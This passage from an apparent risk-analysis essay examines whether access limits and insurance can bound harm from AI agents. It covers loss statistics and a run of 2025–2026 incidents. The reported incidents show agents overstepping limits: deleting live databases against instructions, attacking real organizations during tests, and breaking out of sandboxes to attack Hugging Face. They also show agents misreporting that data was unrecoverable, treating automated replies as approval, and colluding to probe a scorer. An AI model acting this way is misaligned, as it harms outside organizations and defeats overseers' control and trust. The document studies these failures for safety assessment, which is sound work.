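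The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. They beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters probably came from how much it could write and how fast. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, this advantage disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

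In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated chat, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. They had discounted an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to a £1 donation, which Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call "low-stakes". Their study doesn't refute the prediction, but it does weaken part of the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human slowness doesn't matter in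 most areas, and slowness seems to be why the debaters lost.

The prediction may also matter less for access limits than it first appears. A clerk who raises the refund agent's limit isn't obviously acting against her own interest, because the money belongs to the company and the change may save her an afternoon of approvals. The agent only has to persuade her that the request is reasonable. Nobody in the experiments had to decide whether to grant a permission, so we don't know how often this would work.

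A permission that an AI gains by persuading someone may outlast the persuasion's effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. But if the clerk changes her mind next month, the agent keeps its new limit until someone lowers it. A company could make every increase expire and require approval from a second employee who has never talked to the agent. Slowing the agent's messages might also help, although the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

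### Getting past the limit

An AI system might also defeat a limit without anyone's help, as some did in 2025 and 2026. Stix and colleagues treat this as more speculative than the pressure to grant access, because it depends on abilities that nobody can forecast well. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That is true of a bank account with only $20,000 in it, but a system that gets better at finding flaws in software may find one in a limit that is itself software.

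Agents may also start building their own tools. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 62 percent of the new tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025, though people may still have planned and published them. If agents start making tools whenever they need them, a list of what an agent can use may be out of date by the time someone reviews it.

### Earning trust in small jobs

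Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will grant access more carefully than Stix and colleagues fear, because a system has to show that it works in minor uses before anyone gives it important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before they consider putting it in charge of anything larger.

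They also have evidence that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. But one of their examples shows how a system can pass its tests and then fail in use. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

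Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 small refunds without a mistake. If each refund is an independent test, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000. That estimate applies to refunds like the ones it has handled. If the company then lets the agent pay suppliers $1 million at a time, the refund record is much weaker evidence of how often the agent will make mistakes in the new job.

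A misaligned system might also behave well until it has enough access to gain from behaving badly. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect developers to get better at detecting it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to help. They may be right, but the safety would then come from the detection methods rather than the record of good behaviour.

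This problem can arise even if the agent isn't deceptive. Criminals have far more reason to spend months attacking an agent that can pay out $1 million than one that can pay out $20. The agent's record on small jobs may come from a time when nobody was trying very hard to misuse it. Gradual adoption is still a useful safeguard against faults that show up in ordinary work, such as taking instructions too literally, but it is much weaker against faults that appear only when the agent has something worth stealing.

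### People the limits don't bind

A company that deploys an agent can decide what the agent may access, but someone who uses the same model for a crime makes that decision themselves. If they use the developer's online service, the developer can suspend their account when it notices the misuse. If the developer has released the model's weights openly, they can run a copy on their own computers, remove any built-in restrictions and connect it to whatever they like. The developer can't withdraw that copy. Deployment scope therefore can't give the developer a bound for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't choose how the model is deployed.

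Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an AI system, but that caution doesn't slow a criminal who wants to use one against the hospital.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that if governments tried to stop the most capable models from spreading, they would delay it by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Enforcing limits for longer could require governments to license models and restrict open releases, and a single discovery that made training cheaper might still defeat the policy. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the likely targets, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and helping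 schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have adapted to powerful tools before. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders now rely on them. But for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

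A limit built into the target works against any attacker, whatever model they use. If criminals use an open-weight model to send the shop thousands of false claims, the payment service will still stop paying at its daily limit. The shop's $100,000 bound on direct payments still holds, although its honest customers may have to wait for their money. A hospital with poorly protected records has no such limit, and restricting its own AI agents won't limit the harm an outside attacker can do.

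## The view that severity has a distribution and no dependable ceiling

An insurer that covers both the shop and the hospital can't learn from the shop's payment limit how much the hospital might lose. It must also set prices before it knows how carefully either customer will control its agents. Insurers therefore estimate how likely a loss is to exceed $1 million, $100 million or $10 billion, and they expect some chance of a loss above any amount they choose. People who assess AI risk this way distrust any single worst case, because it doesn't show how quickly the chance falls as the loss grows.

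Losses can exceed even what insurers call the "probable maximum loss." Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains the term as the largest loss an insurer could reasonably expect from one catastrophe over a given period. It might be the amount that losses have a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any one year. An insurer that relies on such a figure for 30 years has a 26 percent chance of at least one larger loss.

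### How the chance of harm adds up

In Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and *T* is the number of steps. If *h* is 0.001, that chance is 9.5 percent for an agent that takes 100 steps before anyone reviews its work, and 18.1 percent for one that takes 200.

Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps raises this probability "super-linearly" when *h* is small, which would mean that it more than doubles. Their formula gives the opposite result. If the chance over *T* steps is *P*, the chance over twice as many is:

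1 − (1 − *P*)² = *P* × (2 − *P*)

The multiplier, 2 − *P*, is always less than 2, and in this example it is about 1.9. The formula gives the chance of at least one harmful action, so it doesn't count a second or third. The expected number of harmful actions, *h* × *T*, does exactly double, from 0.1 to 0.2. That number matters more for a refund agent, since every bad refund costs money.

The chance could more than double if later steps were riskier than earlier ones, for example because the agent saved a false note about a customer and kept acting on it. If *h* is 0.001 for the first 100 steps and 0.003 for the next 100, the chance over all 200 is 33 percent, more than three times the chance over the first 100. An assessor who expects this would have to let *h* change from step to step.

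Severity has parts of its own:

severity = magnitude × (1 − *ψ*)

Here *ψ* is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If the shop detects 80 percent of bad refunds in time and recovers the money from 90 percent of those, *ψ* is 0.72, and the shop loses 28 cents of every dollar wrongly paid. An attacker who hides the refunds and moves the money quickly might cut both chances to 30 percent, which would raise the loss to 91 cents.

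An attack can worsen probability, severity and blast radius together, and ignoring this can lead to a large error. Suppose that on 97 percent of days an agent has a 1 percent chance of taking a harmful action, which would lose 28 cents of each dollar of the $10,000 it can reach. On the other 3 percent of days, an attacker raises these figures to 50 percent, 91 cents and $100,000. An assessor who averages each factor separately and multiplies the averages will estimate a loss of about $94 a day. The true average is about $1,390, almost 15 times as much.

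The gap was smaller in Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, where the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks affected 3 percent of all simulated episodes but 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. The simulation's inputs were invented, but it shows why a long record of ordinary days is a poor guide to the largest losses.

### Heavy tails

The usual model of a heavy tail, in which a few huge losses dominate the total, is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define in a form equivalent to this:

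chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*θ* ÷ *x*)^*α*

The smallest loss the formula covers is *θ*. The tail index, *α*, determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller *α* means a heavier tail. If *θ* is $1 million and *α* is 0.8, about one incident in 250 costs more than $1 billion and about one in 63,000 costs more than $1 trillion.

The same formula gives a rough size for the largest of *n* losses. Among *n* incidents, the expected number that exceed *x* is *n* × (*θ* ÷ *x*)^*α*. The largest loss is usually somewhere near the point where this number falls to one:

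largest loss ≈ *θ* × *n*^(1/*α*)

Suppose the record grows from 100 incidents to 10,000. If *α* is 2, the largest loss grows about tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million. If *α* is 0.8, it grows about 316-fold, from $316 million to $100 billion. If losses followed an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, the largest would only about double. Someone who plans for the worst incident on record therefore underestimates later losses by much more when the tail is heavy.

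| Tail index *α* | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Growth in the largest loss, from 100 to 10,000 incidents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times | finite |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 22 times | finite |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | infinite |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 316 times | infinite |
| 0.65 | 4.5 times | about 1,200 times | infinite |

The average is infinite when *α* is 1 or less because large losses don't become rare fast enough. At an *α* of 0.8, losses ten times as large are only 6.3 times rarer, so each tenfold range of losses adds about 58 percent more to the average than the range below it, and the total grows without limit. The average of any real record is finite, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer. At this *α* it would roughly triple between 100 and 10,000 incidents, so an insurer that set its premium from the first 100 would probably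 charge too little.

### Evidence from cyber losses

There are too few well-documented AI incidents to estimate the tail index, *α*, for AI. Losses from cyberattacks and software failures are a reasonable place to start, because many AI incidents would spread through the same systems. Chen and Wang cite two earlier studies that put *α* for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, and they cite a similar range for losses from nuclear accidents. If these estimates are right, cyber losses have no finite average.

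The data behind such estimates are thin. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) began with more than 132,000 cyber events recorded between 2008 and 2020, but only 3,792 had both a monetary loss and the company details it needed. Companies also avoid publicizing their losses, so the missing events may differ from those included.

Loss figures are lacking, so Henderson, Solomko and colleagues counted victims instead in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026). They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that had hit at least two organizations, and found more than 150. Four were already known as catastrophes, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 and the theft of data through a file-transfer program called MOVEit. The researchers reasoned that small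 events might follow the same pattern as large ones, so the many small ones could be used to estimate how often an enormous one will occur.

They estimated a tail index of 0.74, which makes an event with ten times as many victims about 5.5 times rarer. One of their equations mistakenly uses 1.74, which would make it 55 times rarer, but the result they print is correct. They then estimated how often to expect events larger than MOVEit, which had the most victims in their data.

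| Size compared with MOVEit | Average estimate of the years between such events | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 |

The last column shows how much the estimates varied across 10,000 random resamples of the events. For an event 100 times as large as MOVEit, the standard deviation is three times the estimate of 206 years. Even if that estimate is right, the chance of such an event within ten years is about 5 percent.

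Converting victims to dollars adds more uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues assume that an event the size of MOVEit costs $2 billion and that cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, so an event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion. But the CrowdStrike failure cost the most of the four catastrophes and ranked third by number of victims. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, their model predicts a $10 billion event about every 28 years, yet there were nine between 1998 and 2026. They point out that most of the losses in that record came before 2005. They may be right that those years were unusual, but an assessor would need a reason to think that the early years of AI agents will be calmer.

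The data also can't show that the tail follows a power law, the type of curve that includes the Pareto distribution. Two alternatives, in which probability falls faster as severity rises, fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves. Henderson and colleagues used the power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate. They add that victims may limit the damage by reacting. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for instance, companies it hadn't yet reached switched off their computers.

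All of Henderson and colleagues' claims date from before companies used AI agents widely. Agents could make the tail heavier by letting one fault act in more places at once, or lighter by helping defenders respond sooner. We can't tell which from their estimates.

### A ceiling too high to help

Chen and Wang accept that no real loss can be infinite, since the amount of money in the world is finite. They still use infinite-mean models because these often fit the observed losses better, and they warn that simply adding an upper limit can give misleading results.

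The average loss depends heavily on where one puts the ceiling. In the earlier example, *θ* is $1 million and *α* is 0.8. If any loss above the ceiling is counted as equal to it, the average is about $16 million with a ceiling of $1 billion, $75 million with a ceiling of $1 trillion, and $195 million with a ceiling of $100 trillion. Only one incident in 63,000 would exceed $1 trillion, so an assessor with data on a few thousand incidents couldn't tell which of the two higher ceilings was right, even though the average is 2.6 times as large under the higher one.

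Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to handle losses that are finite but have a very high ceiling, *H*. They first stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. If *L* is the smallest possible loss, a loss of *Y* becomes:

*Z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*) ÷ (*H* − *L*))

Small losses barely change. With a ceiling of $1 trillion and a negligible *L*, a $10 billion loss becomes $10.05 billion, while a $900 billion loss becomes $2.3 trillion. The analyst can use standard methods to fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched losses, then convert the result back to the original scale. This gives a finite average, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data.

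*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses this method for war deaths, which can't exceed the world's population. For wars above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, it gives a standard deviation about three times as large as the one calculated directly from past wars.

The method still needs a value for *H*. The world's population and wealth are ceilings, but they don't help a company decide how much money to set aside.

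The payment limit in the refund example is a much lower ceiling, and someone who thinks in distributions can still consider it worth having while allowing for a chance that it fails. Suppose an agent's losses follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1,000, with an *α* of 0.8, and a $100,000 limit works in 99 incidents out of 100. Without the limit, one incident in 10,000 would cost more than $100 million. With it, one in 10,000 would cost more than about $316,000.

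The limit doesn't make the average finite, because the one incident in 100 that gets past it still comes from the same heavy-tailed distribution. The calculation also assumes the limit fails equally often for small and large incidents, so it overstates the benefit if larger sums attract more determined thieves.

### Why insurers fear shared failures

Insurers can cope with large individual losses if they have enough customers whose losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of a full claim during the year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 of them, costing $100 million, and will almost never face more than 150. But if all the customers use the same AI model, and the 1 percent is the chance of a faulty update that causes every customer to make a full claim, the insurer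 will usually pay nothing and will occasionally owe $10 billion. The expected cost is $100 million in both cases, but an insurer with $500 million in reserve could not cover the $10 billion loss.

Insurers call this build-up of related claims accumulation. Taleb and Cirillo describe the same problem among reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer nearly always caps what it will pay on each contract, but if many contracts cover the same source of risk, the caps add up. A spreading attack can have a similar effect. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) treats an attack like an epidemic. In its simulated insurance portfolio, the chance of very large daily losses grew as the attack approached its peak.

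Insurers are already acting, although how closely failures of different AI systems are related still needs to be measured. According to *The coverage gap*, major insurers see "unprecedented correlation" and too little data on AI, and several have asked to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing the news site The Information, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought permission from American states to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. The states approved more than 80 percent of the requests, and the first exclusions took effect in January 2026.

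Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American insurance industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering more for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The insurance broker Marsh has objected that such exclusions will cause more disputes, and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

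Most policies still don't mention AI. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers cover falls under policies that neither include nor exclude it. Insurers may therefore be carrying large risks they have never priced.

This happened with terrorism. Before September 2001, Trout writes, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers usually price a danger well once they recognize it and fail badly when they don't.

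### What a policy limit limits

Insurers can cover heavy-tailed losses by paying each loss only up to a fixed limit. Using the earlier distribution, with *θ* at $1 million and *α* at 0.8, an insurer with a $50 million limit would pay about $6.9 million per incident on average, and it can set a premium for that. Losses above the limit fall on others, and their average is infinite.

Insurance limits and bankruptcy cap how much insurers and companies pay for an incident, but they don't cap the harm. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. If such an error caused $2 billion of harm, the insurer would pay at most $50 million, and the company that caused the harm might owe the other $1.95 billion. If the company had only $500 million, the victims would go without the remaining $1.45 billion.

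The largest AI companies want far more cover than this. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that they would buy billions of dollars' worth, but that such cover "doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialize in AI say these companies' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers profit from demand for cover, and nobody has yet tested their figures in court.

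Coverage limits also make the industry's record harder to interpret. Trout points out that cyber insurers stayed profitable in 2017, when NotPetya cost insurers $3 billion. Claims and related costs came to 32.4 percent of premiums that year. But he also credits careful policy terms, including exclusions and lower limits for catastrophes. The record is therefore good evidence that insurers can protect themselves, but much weaker evidence of how large the total harm might be.

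### Who pays above the limit

Henderson and colleagues think insurers could bear a $200 billion cyber loss every couple of centuries. They note that five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $100 billion each, and two of those cost more than $200 billion. But these disaster figures are for total economic damage, and insurers pay for only part of it.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in a May comment to the US Treasury that private reinsurers can't overcome the limits on the cyber market and that Congress should create a separate federal reinsurance programme. Some people in the industry want the government to back AI liabilities as well. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy changes to help the United States build an AI insurance market that would speed up adoption.

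The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress was preparing this compensation law when it asked for the Brookhaven reactor study. According to Trout, electricity companies had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The act required them to carry insurance, settled who would be liable for an accident, and committed the government to covering losses above what insurers would pay. Insurers formed a pool to share the risk.

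A 1981 study worked backwards from the pool's premiums and found that insurers were assuming a serious reactor accident about once in every 400 years of operation. The government's Reactor Safety Study had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. In 1992, analysts compared both figures with actual accidents and found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This supports the view that people can price a rare disaster with little data, but the comparison covers only how often accidents happen, not how bad they can be. After inflation, the most the pool will pay has hardly risen since 1957.

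Trout thinks AI needs a similar arrangement. He would require the leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, preferably through a company they own together, and would not let any of them use an insurer it owned alone. He warns that a badly designed government guarantee could make developers less careful, because they would expect taxpayers to pay for the worst outcomes. The nuclear pool discourages such carelessness partly by inspecting the plants it insures and charging more for those it considers riskier. Unlike a guarantee, which mostly determines who pays for the harm, such inspections can reduce it.

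Any such scheme would also have to price events that have never happened. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests borrowing from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act's programme requires insurers to calculate each year what they would lose in a set of imagined attacks, such as a car bombing. An AI version could ask every insurer what it would owe if one widely used model failed everywhere on the same day. The government could then add up the answers to get a total that no single insurer can calculate, though someone would still have to choose the scenarios.

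## Whether access limits held in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Anyone who writes an AI disaster scenario for an insurance test has to guess how the safeguards would fail, but can now compare those guesses with real failures. Since mid-2025, AI agents have deleted companies' live databases, broken into outside organizations during safety tests, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

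These incidents count against different claims. The owners of the deleted databases had given their agents far more access than the work required, so no limit failed. Those deletions are evidence of how loosely people grant access, but they don't show that restricting it is useless. In several safety tests, the testers thought they had cut the agents off from the internet but had left a connection open. Such cases cast doubt on whether an assessor can know what an agent can reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past controls that OpenAI had switched on. That attack is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that limits on access bound the harm whatever an agent is trying to do.

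### Access that nobody had restricted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, posted updates while building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database anyway. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically keep the databases agents work on separate from live ones.

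Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, described a similar loss in April 2026. A coding agent working on a test version of his system deleted the live database and its backups within seconds. It had found a credential that someone had created for a minor task but that could also delete live data. The hosting company later recovered the data.

Lemkin relied on an instruction that nothing enforced, and Crane didn't know how much power his credential gave. In both cases, a database the agent couldn't reach would have been safe however badly the agent behaved, as defenders of access limits would predict. Both losses were also far below $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues begin to call a loss more than a "deviation".

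Professional testers can grant too much access as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. It gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

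AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security team noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. An assessor calculating a bound would therefore have to allow for three days rather than one hour.

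AISI doesn't call this an escape, because the agents never tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models. More capable models could do more harm with the same access, and AISI says it didn't revisit its judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### When the only limit is an instruction

AISI then examined similar behaviour in a simulation, where no real systems were at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, and it notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour.

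AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. A company that relies on an agent to request approval therefore needs something that stops the agent from acting until a person has approved.

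OpenAI's tests gave the opposite ranking. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, which show that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent.

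Both sets of results could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's tests began by giving the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report. AISI also warns that a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. How well a model obeys instructions evidently depends heavily on the test, so an assessor trying to bound the worst incident would do better to assume that the agent will ignore its instructions.

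OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, and Punto Informatico gives the same kind of behaviour as the reason for shelving it. OpenAI refused to deploy this model despite the commercial pressure that Stix and colleagues describe. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI says that the newer model has stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests and that broader access requires extra security checks.

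### Limits that someone set up wrongly

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. In each test, the instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

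The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognized that the system was real but carried on.

In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

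An internal research model caused the third incident. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the target as real and stopped.

An assessor who accepted the statement "no internet access" would have put the worst credible harm to outsiders at zero, as reactor engineers did in the 1950s when they trusted the containment. Learning that the statement was false would not have given her a new estimate. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed, so no list of its targets would have included that company. The registry's security systems limited how many machines the package reached by removing it, with no involvement from Anthropic or Irregular.

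Detection was also slow. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review old tests. The two organizations it initially reached hadn't detected anything. If a harm continues until someone intervenes, almost any limit on its daily rate would fail to contain the total over a three-month delay.

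Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing a task it had set them and had false information about where they were. It also notes that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The distinction between operational and alignment failure matters for training better models, but it does not change the intrusion that the three organizations suffered.

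Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July. An OpenAI model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. The model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's data. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. One supplier's mistake therefore affected competing developers that run their own security teams, a common-cause failure like the one that disabled the shutdown relays in the West German reactor.

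A setup error at AISI ended differently because a second, independent limit contained it. In a test published in December 2026, the institute gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra more access to a simulated company network than it had intended, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models took over the network in all 23 completed runs. But AISI had kept the internet off throughout the test, so the error spoiled part of a measurement and did not expose outsiders to an attack.

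### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. For most of the attack, the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and for the rest they used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off the classifiers that would normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

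OpenAI instead isolated each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact the others. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through a shared internal service. But agents used this service to leave one another messages, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages this way and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, and OpenAI let the agents continue. At Knight Capital, by contrast, employees had generally not read the emails that mentioned the fault.

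The agents used the service so heavily that it broke down on 4 July. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover while investigating the failure. They took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. They resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a flaw that nobody had known about.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These totals are approximate because, METR says, its data missed a small part of the activity and the AI systems it used to read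 much of the material were often unreliable.

The agents targeted Hugging Face in pursuit of their assigned tasks, not out of hostility to the company. Many had been given tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

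Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live data-processing machines. They obtained credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied users' private files, took over one customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another company to store material.

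Much remained unharmed. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked. The agents changed a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a release. Modal says nobody compromised its underlying platform. Some permissions inside Hugging Face worked as intended. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials but couldn't use them to read the wider system's secrets.

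It is unclear who stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, replaced at least two stolen credentials and disclosed the incident on 16 July, when OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to other agents, which had gone on to take control of part of its research infrastructure. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July and stopped the tests. By then the agents had been able to reach the internet for 12 days, and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

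OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert helps only if the team acts on it, and on 27 June the responders had two weeks' warning and didn't stop the run. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

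### Two government attacks

According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Without knowing what access OpenAI meant the agent to have, we can't tell whether someone granted it too much access, made a mistake or set a limit that failed.

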